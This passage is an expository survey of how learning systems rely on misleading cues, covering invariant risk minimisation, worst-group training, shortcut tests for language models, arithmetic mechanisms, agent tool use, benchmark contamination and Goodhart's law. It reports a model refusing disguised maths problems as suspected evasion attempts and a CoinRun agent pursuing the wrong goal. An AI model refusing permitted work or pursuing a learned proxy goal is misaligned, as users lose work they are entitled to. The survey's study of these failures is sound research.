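The coloured digits have one unstable cue and two training environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed cases with more unstable cues. For linear models in their setting, IRM finds the right solution if there are more training environments than unstable cues. Otherwise, it relies on unstable cues.

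To see why, suppose each digit also has a border that matches the label in 90% of cases in the first environment and 80% in the second, while the digit's colour matches it in 80% and 90%. If the two cues make their errors independently, their sum is equally informative in both environments. IRM would not penalise relying on this sum, and the simplified loss would be 0.34 in each environment, well below the 0.75 for shape. But if each cue were right only 10% of the time in a new environment, both would be wrong for 81% of the digits.

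Photographs probably contain many more unstable features than any dataset has environments. Arjovsky and colleagues' own theory had a similar requirement, which they considered pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also showed that a non-linear model can behave almost exactly like the ideal one on the training environments but like an ordinarily trained one on inputs far from them. The penalty cannot prevent this because it is computed only on the training environments.

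Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both co-written the IRM paper, tested how much such methods help in practice in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They compared ordinary training with eight alternatives on seven image collections, each divided into environments such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained 45,900 networks, hiding one environment at a time for testing. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% correct in the hidden environments, IRM 66.0% and the best alternative 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average under any of the three procedures they used to choose the settings.

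Results on the coloured digits depended heavily on how the researchers chose settings such as λ. When they chose the settings that gave the best accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, averaged over the three possible test environments. When they used data from the test environment instead, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. Colour can also predict the label in the held-out training data, so choosing settings by accuracy there can favour those that let the model rely on colour despite the penalty. But a developer who had labelled data from the new environment for choosing settings could train on them instead.

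IRM also did poorly in other coloured-digit experiments. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), it did no better than ordinary training on a different set of coloured digits, even with the original code, while a network given grey digits worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that IRM's practical penalty also failed when colour was the stable cue and shape the unstable one.

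Stable relations may still be worth finding despite these results. In most of the seven collections, the style of the picture changes but a dog in a cartoon is still labelled "dog", so ordinary training may already find a rule that carries over. Arjovsky and colleagues had themselves suggested that ordinary training should often do well when people label images by looking at them. They expected invariance to matter more when the label comes from elsewhere, such as a biopsy that accompanies an X-ray. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that each method assumes its own kind of invariance, and that nobody can test this assumption in advance.

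### Training for the worst-off group

If developers know which cue is misleading, they can train against it directly. Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested this in 2020 with the Waterbirds dataset. They pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, so that 95% of the training birds had a matching background. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as a combination of label and misleading attribute, which gives Waterbirds four groups.

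| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that looked only at the background would be right for 95% of these images and wrong for every bird in the two small groups. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy in the group where it does worst, would be zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore replaced the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

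minimise, over classifiers h: max over groups g of (average loss of h in g)

During training, the method gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. In the experiments, ordinary training reached about 97% accuracy on average but only 60% in the worst group. The method raised worst-group accuracy to about 77%, and adding a strong penalty on large weights raised it to about 85%. Without the penalty, a large network can memorise all 56 training images of waterbirds on land. The loss on those images then falls almost to zero, so giving them more weight has little effect.

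The method works on Waterbirds because the training data contain some birds on the wrong background. Treating the two training environments of the coloured digits as groups would not help. Colour is right in at least 80% of cases in both environments and shape is right in 75%, so colour has the better worst case.

In 2022, Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson found that much of a network's reliance on misleading cues comes from its last layer. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then retrained only the last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from about 75% to about 93%. The ordinary network must therefore have learned features that distinguish the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. This fits only partly with Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that earlier layers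 can discard information about the object. How much retraining the last layer can recover probably depends on the data and the type of network.

These methods all require someone to record the background of at least some images, which is impossible if nobody has noticed the cue. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, tries to find the exceptional images without such records. A trained network classifies most images by a shared rule but fits the exceptions one by one, so a fixed disturbance of the input should change its predictions for the exceptions more often. Kumar used the images identified this way to rebalance the training data, which raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. The starting figures in these three studies range from 57% to 75%, so their final figures are not directly comparable. Kumar's method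 also works only if the training data contains exceptions, so it would detect nothing if there were no images of waterbirds on land.

### The case for broader training data

Developers can also collect more varied data in the hope that misleading cues will stop predicting the label. A comparison in D'Amour and colleagues' results supports this approach. ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, recognised 25.9% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. A larger network that had first trained on about 300 million other images recognised 52.0%. In 2021, OpenAI reported an even clearer difference for CLIP, a network it had trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP and an older network both scored 76% on ImageNet, but CLIP scored 72% on ObjectNet and the older network scored 33%. Alex Fang and colleagues compared possible explanations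 in 2022 and attributed most of CLIP's advantage to the variety of its training images.

John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues found a more general pattern in 2021. They compared the accuracy of many classifiers inside and outside their training environments. After they rescaled the percentages, the results for many pairs of environments lay close to a straight line. Accuracy was usually lower outside, but the classifiers that did better inside also did better outside. If this always held, developers could largely ignore cues and work on ordinary accuracy, but the study included exceptions, including a set of tissue images from different hospitals.

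The line is also of little use for comparing networks of the same design. Among D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50, accuracy on ImageNet had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with accuracy on ObjectNet, which is within the range chance could produce.

The kind of variety matters more than the number of environments. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds an environment to the coloured digits. When colour agreed with the label in 70% of the added cases, accuracy in the worst environment remained far below the typical level. When the added data reversed the link between colour and label, the gap narrowed greatly. This may be because the reversal makes colour a less reliable cue than shape overall. If colour is right in 90%, 80% and 70% of cases in three equally large environments, it is right in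 80% overall and is still a better cue than shape. If the third figure is 20%, colour is right in only 63% overall, and shape becomes the better cue.

Altering the training images can also produce variety. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe this as removing features, since a network trained on randomly recoloured pictures can no longer rely on colour. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, cover the part of an image that most affects a network's answer, then train the network on the covered image with the same label. A network that recognised a swan by its neck must then use the head or wings, which resembles Brunswik's substitution of one cue for another. They report gains of 5.7 points on ImageNet with one network and 18 points on artistic versions of its classes. However, covering the neck leaves the water visible. The method includes a check meant to preserve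 the object's identity, but if the network judges identity partly by the background, the check could accept images that teach it a new shortcut.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) retrained two models that answer questions about images, using examples with many kinds of misleading cue. As the share of these examples grew, the models did better on kinds of misleading cue they had not met in training but worse on images without misleading cues. Such images are likely to be more common in use, so the tradeoff may not be worthwhile for every application.

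A model can also pick up a new misleading cue when it adapts to new categories. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests classifiers that learn to recognise sounds from one or five examples per category. Accuracy fell when a test clip's background was no longer linked to its category, and fell further when the background more often matched the examples from a different category.

### When better accuracy inside means worse accuracy outside

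The coloured digits show how the relation that Miller and colleagues found can reverse. Suppose several classifiers use colour for a share s of the digits and shape for the rest. In training, colour is right in 85% of cases on average and shape in 75%, so the classifiers' accuracy is 75% plus 10 points times s. In the reversed environment, colour is right in only 10% of cases, so their accuracy is 75% minus 65 points times s. A classifier that is one point more accurate than another in training is therefore six and a half points less accurate in the reversed environment. In a new environment where colour is right in 80% of cases, it would instead be half a point more accurate.

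In 2025, Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to question the standard test collections. If better accuracy in the training environments reliably accompanies better accuracy in the test environment, then relying on unstable cues does little harm there, and the collection is a poor test of methods designed to avoid them. They found that most commonly used collections have this problem, which may help explain why the alternatives to ordinary training looked so unhelpful in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison.

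In another 2025 study, Salaudeen, Haoran Zhang and colleagues searched test sets for groups of images on which classifiers that did better in training did worse. Such groups sometimes made up more than half of a test set that, as a whole, showed the usual positive relation. They are easy to miss in an average. If 95% of new digits came from the environment where colour is right in 80% of cases and 5% from the reversed one, classifiers that relied more on colour would still do slightly better overall.

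The researchers searched for images that produced the reversal, so finding some is less surprising than it seems. But they report that the images in these groups also shared recognisable features, which chance alone would not explain. The positive relation therefore appears to hold for many averages, but it is weak evidence about any particular group of cases.

### Detecting that the environment has changed

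A classifier that fails in a new environment would do less harm if it could recognise the change and stop answering. This is sometimes possible when the inputs look different. A program can measure how far a new image is from the training images, check whether the classifier is unusually unsure, or check whether several networks disagree. D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs of their ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 16% of ImageNet's test images but 51% of ObjectNet's. When the ImageNet images were limited to classes that ObjectNet also contains, the pairs still disagreed on only 25%.

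Disagreement works as a warning if the networks have learned different rules. When one cue is much simpler than the others, they may all learn that cue and agree on a wrong answer.

Other warning signs of unfamiliar inputs are also unreliable. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that a model trained to estimate how probable an image is could rate pictures of house numbers as more probable than the pictures of animals and vehicles it had learned from. Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that many detection methods measure the wrong thing. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only what separates the two. If an aeroplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently call it a cat. The classifier can also be unsure about an ordinary picture of an animal that looks like both.

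All these methods work from the inputs, so none can detect a change that affects only the link between inputs and target. One popular method, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of training-environment cases above it equals the classifier's accuracy there. If the classifier is 90% accurate, 90% of those cases lie above the threshold. The method then estimates accuracy in a new environment as the share of new cases above the same threshold. If someone used orchard A's colour rule in orchard B, this method would estimate 90% accuracy instead of the true 10%.

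*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares this and other methods of estimating accuracy without labels. They failed on datasets in which a misleading attribute was strongly correlated with the label and the mix of groups changed. The researchers also tested groups defined only by object category, to find out whether the changed mix was responsible. The ranking of the estimates then matched that of the true accuracies reasonably well, with average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. The misleading correlation therefore seems to cause much of the failure. This is a practical problem even when the inputs do change, because a network that relies on the background can be just as confident about a waterbird in a forest as about a land bird there.

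Checking outcomes can reveal a change that doesn't show in the inputs, and a large change takes only a few checks to detect. If a rule is right 90% of the time, three randomly chosen cases will all be wrong only one time in a thousand, so a buyer who cuts open three fruits from orchard B and finds three errors has good reason to stop using the rule. Smaller changes take more checks. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires about 70 cases. Random selection matters because checking only the answers the classifier is unsure about would miss its confident errors.

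## Language models and agents: cues or general rules, from 2019

Checking outcomes can show that a program has stopped working, but not which rule it was using. The rule is especially hard to identify in a language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, because people use the same model to answer questions, do sums and write programs. Some researchers think these models mostly match familiar patterns, while others think they learn general methods. Under both views, a model should answer familiar problems correctly, but the views differ on what should happen when a problem's surface details change and its structure stays the same.

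*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a test that changes a problem's wording, layout or surrounding text but preserves its meaning, so a model that reasons about the content should give the same answer. Researchers can also keep the words but change the structure so that a different answer is correct.

Small differences in accuracy can arise by chance, so it helps to compare matched pairs of problems. As *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) recounts, Bowen Jiang and colleagues did this in 2024 with logic problems, changing names and other details but not the logic. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs where the model was right on one version and wrong on the other. Suppose there are 200 pairs, and the model is right only on the original in 24 of them and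 only on the altered version in six. If the change made no difference, these 30 pairs should split about evenly. The test statistic is:

(24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 10.8

Chance alone produces a value this large about once in a thousand tests. Jiang and colleagues found predictable shifts in accuracy and concluded that the models relied on superficial patterns. But a model may rely only partly on such patterns. In the example, the change lowers the model's accuracy by only nine percentage points.

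### Word overlap as a cue to meaning

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes an early test in which a model has to decide whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by using the grammar of the passive, or by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. To distinguish these two methods, the test included sentences with the same words but different implications.

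Word overlap was a valid cue in MNLI, the collection of 392,702 sentence pairs used to train the models. Among the pairs with complete overlap, 2,158 supported the heuristic and 261 contradicted it, so it was right 89% of the time. Pairs with complete overlap made up less than 1% of the collection, so a model that got all 261 exceptions wrong would have lost almost no accuracy.

The researchers used templates to write 30,000 new pairs with complete overlap, a set they called HANS. The heuristic was wrong for half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". Four models that had done well on MNLI were nearly always right on the pairs where the heuristic worked, but mostly scored below 10% on the rest, where guessing would give 50%. BERT, one of the best models of the time, had scored 84% on MNLI but failed on every pair that swapped subject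 and object.

The new sentences were also harder for people, and crowd workers were right 76% of the time. But they were right about equally often whether the heuristic was right or wrong, so the difficulty does not explain the result.

When the researchers added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. Some of the improvement carried over to kinds of sentence the researchers had left out. But the added examples could also teach a new heuristic. In one version, the researchers included passive sentences that did not imply the second sentence but none that did. BERT then got every example of the omitted kind wrong, probably because it had learned to answer no to passive sentences.

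### Answers that are common as text

Later language models were trained on much of the text on the internet, so researchers could rarely count the training examples that supported a heuristic. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead started from the models' training task. They reasoned that a model trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on a task where likelihood is irrelevant.

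One such task was to decode a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It also did better on tasks that are common on the internet than on rare tasks of about the same difficulty.

| Common task | Correct | Rare task | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
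| Decode a shift of 1 | 82% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |

The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting serves as a control because ascending and descending order appear on web pages about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly in 82% of ascending cases and 80% of descending ones, so reversing an order was not difficult in itself.

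A preference for common answers can improve accuracy in ordinary use. Suppose a model has to say whether a sentence has 29 or 30 letters, its count is right 80% of the time, and 30 is the correct answer ten times as often as 29. By Bayes' rule, even when the model counts 29, the odds are 5 to 2 in favour of 30. Always answering 30 is right 91% of the time, compared with 80% for relying on the count. But on a test with equal numbers of each length, always answering 30 is right only half the time. GPT-4 made this mistake in one of the researchers' examples, answering 30 for a string of 29 letters.

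These effects were smaller in reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. o1 joined the first letters of words correctly 100% of the time and the second letters 99.9% of the time. On the cipher, its accuracy still rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

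The rare tasks also remained harder in some cases. When all the words began with the same letter, o1 did better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. It used far more intermediate text to join second letters than first letters, though it was equally accurate at both. Accuracy near 100% can therefore hide a difference that appears on harder problems.

### Competition problems in disguise

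Newer models have been more robust to changes in form. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the words, wrote the text up and down the columns of a grid, or interleaved it with another problem. When a disguise needed decoding, they told the model how to undo it.

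GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. The accuracy of two open-weight models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, fell by 53% and 47%. Accuracy also depended on the type of disguise. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65% when it ran up and down the columns.

The small losses are good evidence that the strongest models do not depend on the usual appearance of a problem. They are weaker evidence that the models worked out the mathematics, because the problems and their answers had been public for some time. A model that remembered a problem would need to decode only enough to recognise it. The large losses are also hard to interpret. Language models receive text in chunks of several letters, so splitting words into single letters makes the task harder for them in a way it does not for people. Golikov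 and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if the model reached its length limit before finishing.

### Two ways to add numbers

Researchers can also look inside a model to see how it reaches an answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this for short sums in four language models, mainly Llama3-8B. The models had to answer without writing out steps.

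To find which parts of a model mattered, the researchers ran it on one sum, such as 226 − 68, and replaced one part's activity with its activity from a different sum. If the probability of the correct answer fell, that part mattered. The parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the later layers, where the answer emerged, about 200 neurons per layer were enough.

Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. It takes several such neurons together to produce the answer. Suppose one raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another those of results ending in 8, and a third those of results from 140 to 165. The first two both raise the scores of 158, 168 and 178, and of these the third raises only the score of 158.

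Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to a simple pattern of this kind. They called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models had neither memorised every sum nor learned a single procedure like the column method taught in schools.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a very different mechanism in a small network that they had trained only on modular addition. This works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Their clock had 113 positions. The network represented each number as a rotation around a circle, and added two numbers by combining their rotations:

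1. Turn a into an angle of 360° × a/113, and b into 360° × b/113.
2. Add the angles, using the rule cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the corresponding rule for sines.
3. Score each possible answer c by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the combined angle. The score is highest, at 1, when c is correct.

For 100 + 50, the angles are 318.6° and 159.3°. They add up to 477.9°, or 117.9° past a full turn, which is the angle for 37, the correct answer. The next number, 38, is only 3.2° away and scores 0.998, so a small error could change the answer. The network avoids this by also using faster rotations. Multiplying each step by 40 puts neighbouring numbers 127° apart, and 38 then scores −0.61. The two scores add up to 2 for the correct answer and 0.39 for 38.

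The network first memorised the training sums and failed on others. The circular method then developed gradually alongside the memorised answers, and performance on new sums improved sharply only as training removed the memorised part. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised answers had been interfering with the general method. Someone who tested the network early, or looked only at its accuracy, would have missed that the method was already forming. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found that changing the training settings could lead networks to learn different mechanisms for the same task.

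Both mechanisms add up partial scores for each possible answer, so a bag of heuristics and a general method are less different than their names suggest. In the small network, one formula produces the scores for every pair of numbers. In Llama3-8B, each neuron covers its own range or pattern, and nothing guarantees that the neurons together cover every sum. But a number's approximate size and its remainders are enough to identify it, so a well-organised set of such neurons could amount to a general method. Nikankin and colleagues note that another study found circular patterns in language models too, though they consider these only part of the mechanism.

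Each finding also covers only a narrow set of problems. Nikankin and colleagues located the mechanism using only sums that the model got right, with numbers up to 1,000. A model that writes out its steps may use a different method. The small network's rule is general only across the 12,769 pairs of numbers on its clock, and the network cannot do ordinary addition.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

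A model can predict accurately without having learned the law behind its data. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from its elliptical orbit, decades before Isaac Newton explained such orbits by gravity. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained on orbits had learned anything like Newton's law.

They trained it on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further on the related task of predicting the force acting on a planet. A network that had already learned to represent forces should have adapted easily, but this one gave poor answers. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its answers, the result did not resemble Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas.

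The network may have contained some information about forces that the extra training failed to bring out. It could also do well on its original task without calculating forces. Still, the experiment shows that accurate prediction of orbits is weak evidence that a network has learned how gravity works. The difference between predicting orbits and learning gravity would matter in a case that the shapes of past orbits do not cover, such as a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway round.

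### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

An agent is a program that takes a series of actions, such as moving through a game or searching the web. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that lead to success. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published a well-known example of how this training can go wrong, using the computer game CoinRun. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

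The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward on every training level. Agents trained with the coin placed at random in some levels missed it less often.

An agent can learn an imperfect cue, but a somewhat weaker one may have no effect. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to use a web search tool and a Python interpreter on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The factual questions usually called for a search, and the researchers added an irrelevant cue to them, such as a tag resembling a web index entry. They then added the same cue to mathematics problems.

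The agent searched the web on 0.9% of simple mathematics problems without the web index tag and on 40.1% with it. The researchers also tested another cue, an instruction to put the final answer inside certain tags, and varied how many of the training examples with that cue were factual questions. The table shows how much this cue increased searching on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Training examples with the cue that called for search | Increase on harder problems | Increase on simpler problems |
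|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect largely vanished between 80% and 70%, although a cue that is right 70% of the time is still informative. These results are not enough to treat 80% as a general threshold, because they come from one cue and one fairly small model, trained once at each level. In Park and colleagues' experiments with added textures, image classifiers relied noticeably on a texture even when it matched the object in only half of the training images.

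Cues that suggested programming, such as a Python file header, had little effect when the researchers added them to the mathematics problems in training. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the agent having learned to use search well but not Python. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics hardly changed. If that is right, agents could become more prone to such errors as they improve. But the comparison involves only two tools, which differ in other ways too. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since programming cues added to the factual questions increased searching by 3.5 points at most.

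An unnecessary search often does no harm because the agent can ignore what it finds, so a developer who checks only final answers may miss the problem. Yang and colleagues removed almost all the unnecessary searches by penalising each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary. This works only if the second model can tell when a tool is needed.

### Robots that follow the scene

Robots can make a similar mistake. Many now use a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, taught a real robot to put a cup on one of two targets. In training, the cup was always green when the instruction was to use the right-hand target. When the instruction was to use the left-hand target, the cup was purple and there was a blue towel in the background.

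One network, SmolVLA-V1, succeeded in every trial where the scene matched the instruction. When the researchers swapped the instructions, it followed the scene in all 40 trials. Another network, SmolVLA, learned from the same demonstrations but started from a different pretrained model of images and language. In the swapped trials, it followed the scene 27.5% of the time and the instruction 47.5% of the time. The demonstrations alone therefore did not determine how much a network relied on the scene.

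A network can ignore the misleading cue and still fail to follow the instruction. In a simulated task where the camera angle was the cue, SmolVLA never went for the object the angle suggested, but it completed the instructed task only 10% of the time. A larger network, π0, attempted the wrong task in 99% of cases.

To find out how the scene affected the movements, Gerigk and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the image or the instruction at different layers. In the networks they examined, the image biased the early layers towards the action that usually went with the scene. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to correct this, but the correction was weak or absent in networks more prone to the error.

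The researchers then trained the networks while repeatedly changing how they represented the parts of the image that identified the task, which made the instruction a more reliable guide. On the real robot, SmolVLA-V1 went from never following the swapped instructions to always following them. The method worked less reliably with another network, π0.5, which still followed the scene about 90% of the time in one of three simulated runs. The researchers also chose the method's strength partly by its success on swapped instructions, which requires already knowing the cue. All the experiments used only two tasks at a time.

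### What benchmark scores show

Most claims about the general abilities of language models rest on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems. A score is good evidence of a general method only if the model could not have done as well by remembering the answers or using cues specific to the benchmark.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. OpenAI released an audit of the benchmark in February 2026 and concluded that it no longer measured programming ability well. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

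If a model has seen a share s of the problems and remembers all their solutions, and it can solve a share p of the rest, its score is:

score = s + (1 − s) × p

A score of 80% could then come from a model that has seen none of the problems and can solve 80% of them, or from one that has seen half and can solve 60% of the others. The score alone can't distinguish the two, and showing that the model is bad at programming would require a test on new problems.

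The audit also found tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had this fault, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark. A good programmer could lose points on these problems, while a model that remembered the accepted solution would pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect remembering more solutions rather than having more skill.

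ARC-AGI-3 avoids much of this by using games that are new to the model. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

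Memorised answers are unlikely to explain a rise this large, because the foundation does not publish the games it uses for these scores. The results are strong evidence against the claim that language models can only handle problems like those in their training data. But the games share a format and design style, and developers can practise on the public examples, so some of the rise may come from better methods for this kind of game. Retesting a model on games it can already solve, with the colours or controls changed, would help to show how much.

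The score also depends on the software around the model, which controls what information the model receives and keeps. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The higher score measures what the model and that software can do together. The model was the same in both cases, so the 37-point difference is not evidence that it improved. Neither score shows how well the model would do at work where it gets little feedback, because a game responds to every move.

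### Knowing a rule and knowing when to use it

In several of these failures, the system had the ability it needed but did not use it. Other researchers had shown that BERT could distinguish the subject of a sentence from its object, yet it ignored the difference when judging what a sentence implied. The CoinRun agent could have reached the coin but did not. These cases suggest that even a general rule needs a cue for when to apply it, because the rule itself does not specify which situations call for it.

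Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52% of its accuracy on the disguised competition problems, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that safety training had led it to treat scrambled text as an attempt to get around its restrictions. If they are right, the model took scrambled text as a cue to bad intentions and refused without using its mathematical ability.

Reminding a model of a method can also help. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that prompts containing a general strategy improved the decoding of shift ciphers, especially for less common shifts, possibly because the prompts explained what to do at the end of the alphabet. This fits the idea that the models could carry out the steps but did not reliably start them, but the prompts might instead have supplied a step that the models lacked.

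The argument does not apply to every rule. In 226 − 68, the minus sign is part of the problem and specifies the operation, so the model does not have to use it to infer anything hidden. The modular addition network did not even have to select an operation, because it had only one task.

A system can also try a rule and check the result. Someone who solves an equation can check the answer by substituting it back in, however unusual the equation looks. Other checks rely on cues. Someone who does not know a cipher's shift can try all 25 and keep the one that gives readable English, but this fails if the original message was a random string of letters.

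The argument is therefore strongest when the right choice of rule depends on something the system cannot observe, such as what a user intends or whether a question needs information from the web. A system with a general rule then still relies on cues, but for the smaller decision of whether to use the rule. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time when it uses a rule and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If a cue prompts the model to use the rule in 90% of the cases that need it, the model is right in about 91% of them. In an environment where the cue works in only half of these cases, the model is right in about 60%, even though the rule is as accurate as before.

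When accuracy falls, a developer can tell the model explicitly to use the rule on the cases it got wrong before trying to improve the rule itself. If accuracy recovers, the model needs training on when to use the rule, with examples like those that improved BERT's results on HANS.

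## Cues that fail because they are pursued or imitated, 1973 to 2026

Most of the cues described so far failed by accident, as when a paved road near Budapest attracted mayflies and hospital X-ray markers misled a network. But when people use cues to judge one another, someone may gain by displaying the cue without having the target. If a bank lends more readily to people in good suits, people who cannot repay have a reason to buy one, and the bank's rule weakens the link between suits and repayment that it relies on.

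### Signals that cost the less able more

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when a cue can stay informative even though people choose whether to display it. Employers cannot tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them, so they have to judge by visible attributes. Spence used "indices" for attributes applicants cannot control, such as age, and "signals" for those they can change, such as education. Changing a signal takes time, effort or money.

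A signal distinguishes applicants only if it costs the more productive ones less. Otherwise, everyone facing the same wages would acquire the same amount of it. In Spence's example, some applicants produce 1 and others 2. For the less productive applicants, y units of education cost y, and for the more productive ones they cost y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else, so applicants choose either none or exactly y*.

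- The less productive workers choose none if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* must be above 1.
- The more productive workers choose y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* must be below 2.

If y* is 1.5, a less productive worker would have 0.5 left after paying for the education, and does better taking the wage of 1 without it. A more productive worker would have 1.25 left, and so gets the education. Every new hire then confirms the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive, although education in this example does not make anyone more productive.

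The cue is perfectly valid, but it can leave everyone worse off. If a quarter of the workers are less productive, an employer who ignored education would pay everyone the average, 1.75. When education is used as a signal, the less productive workers are left with 1 and the others with 1.25.

Spence's two conditions also show what happens when a new technology makes a signal cheaper. The table extends his example.

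| Change | Cost to less productive | Cost to more productive | Values of y* that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | y | y/2 | 1 to 2 |
| Both costs halve | y/2 | y/4 | 2 to 4 |
| Costs become equal | y/4 | y/4 | None |
| The more productive save most | y/2 | y/10 | 2 to 10 |

A signal that has become easier to produce can therefore still work if the employer asks for more of it and it remains harder for weaker applicants to produce than for stronger ones. An employer can ask for more years of education more easily than for a better cover letter, because a letter that already fits the job perfectly can't be made to fit it better.

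### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. A common version from 1997 is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where the French authorities paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

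*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which pursuing a cue can make it a poor guide to its target. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2018), illustrates them with height as a cue to basketball skill.

| Variant | Why the cue fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores are partly due to error | A random seven-foot person is probably a worse player than the best player, who is 6'3" |
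| Extremal | Very high scores come from unusual cases | The tallest person on record, at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Changing the cue does not change the target, or the reverse | Someone takes up basketball in order to grow taller |
| Adversarial | Other people produce the cue for their own purposes | Aspiring players lie about their height |

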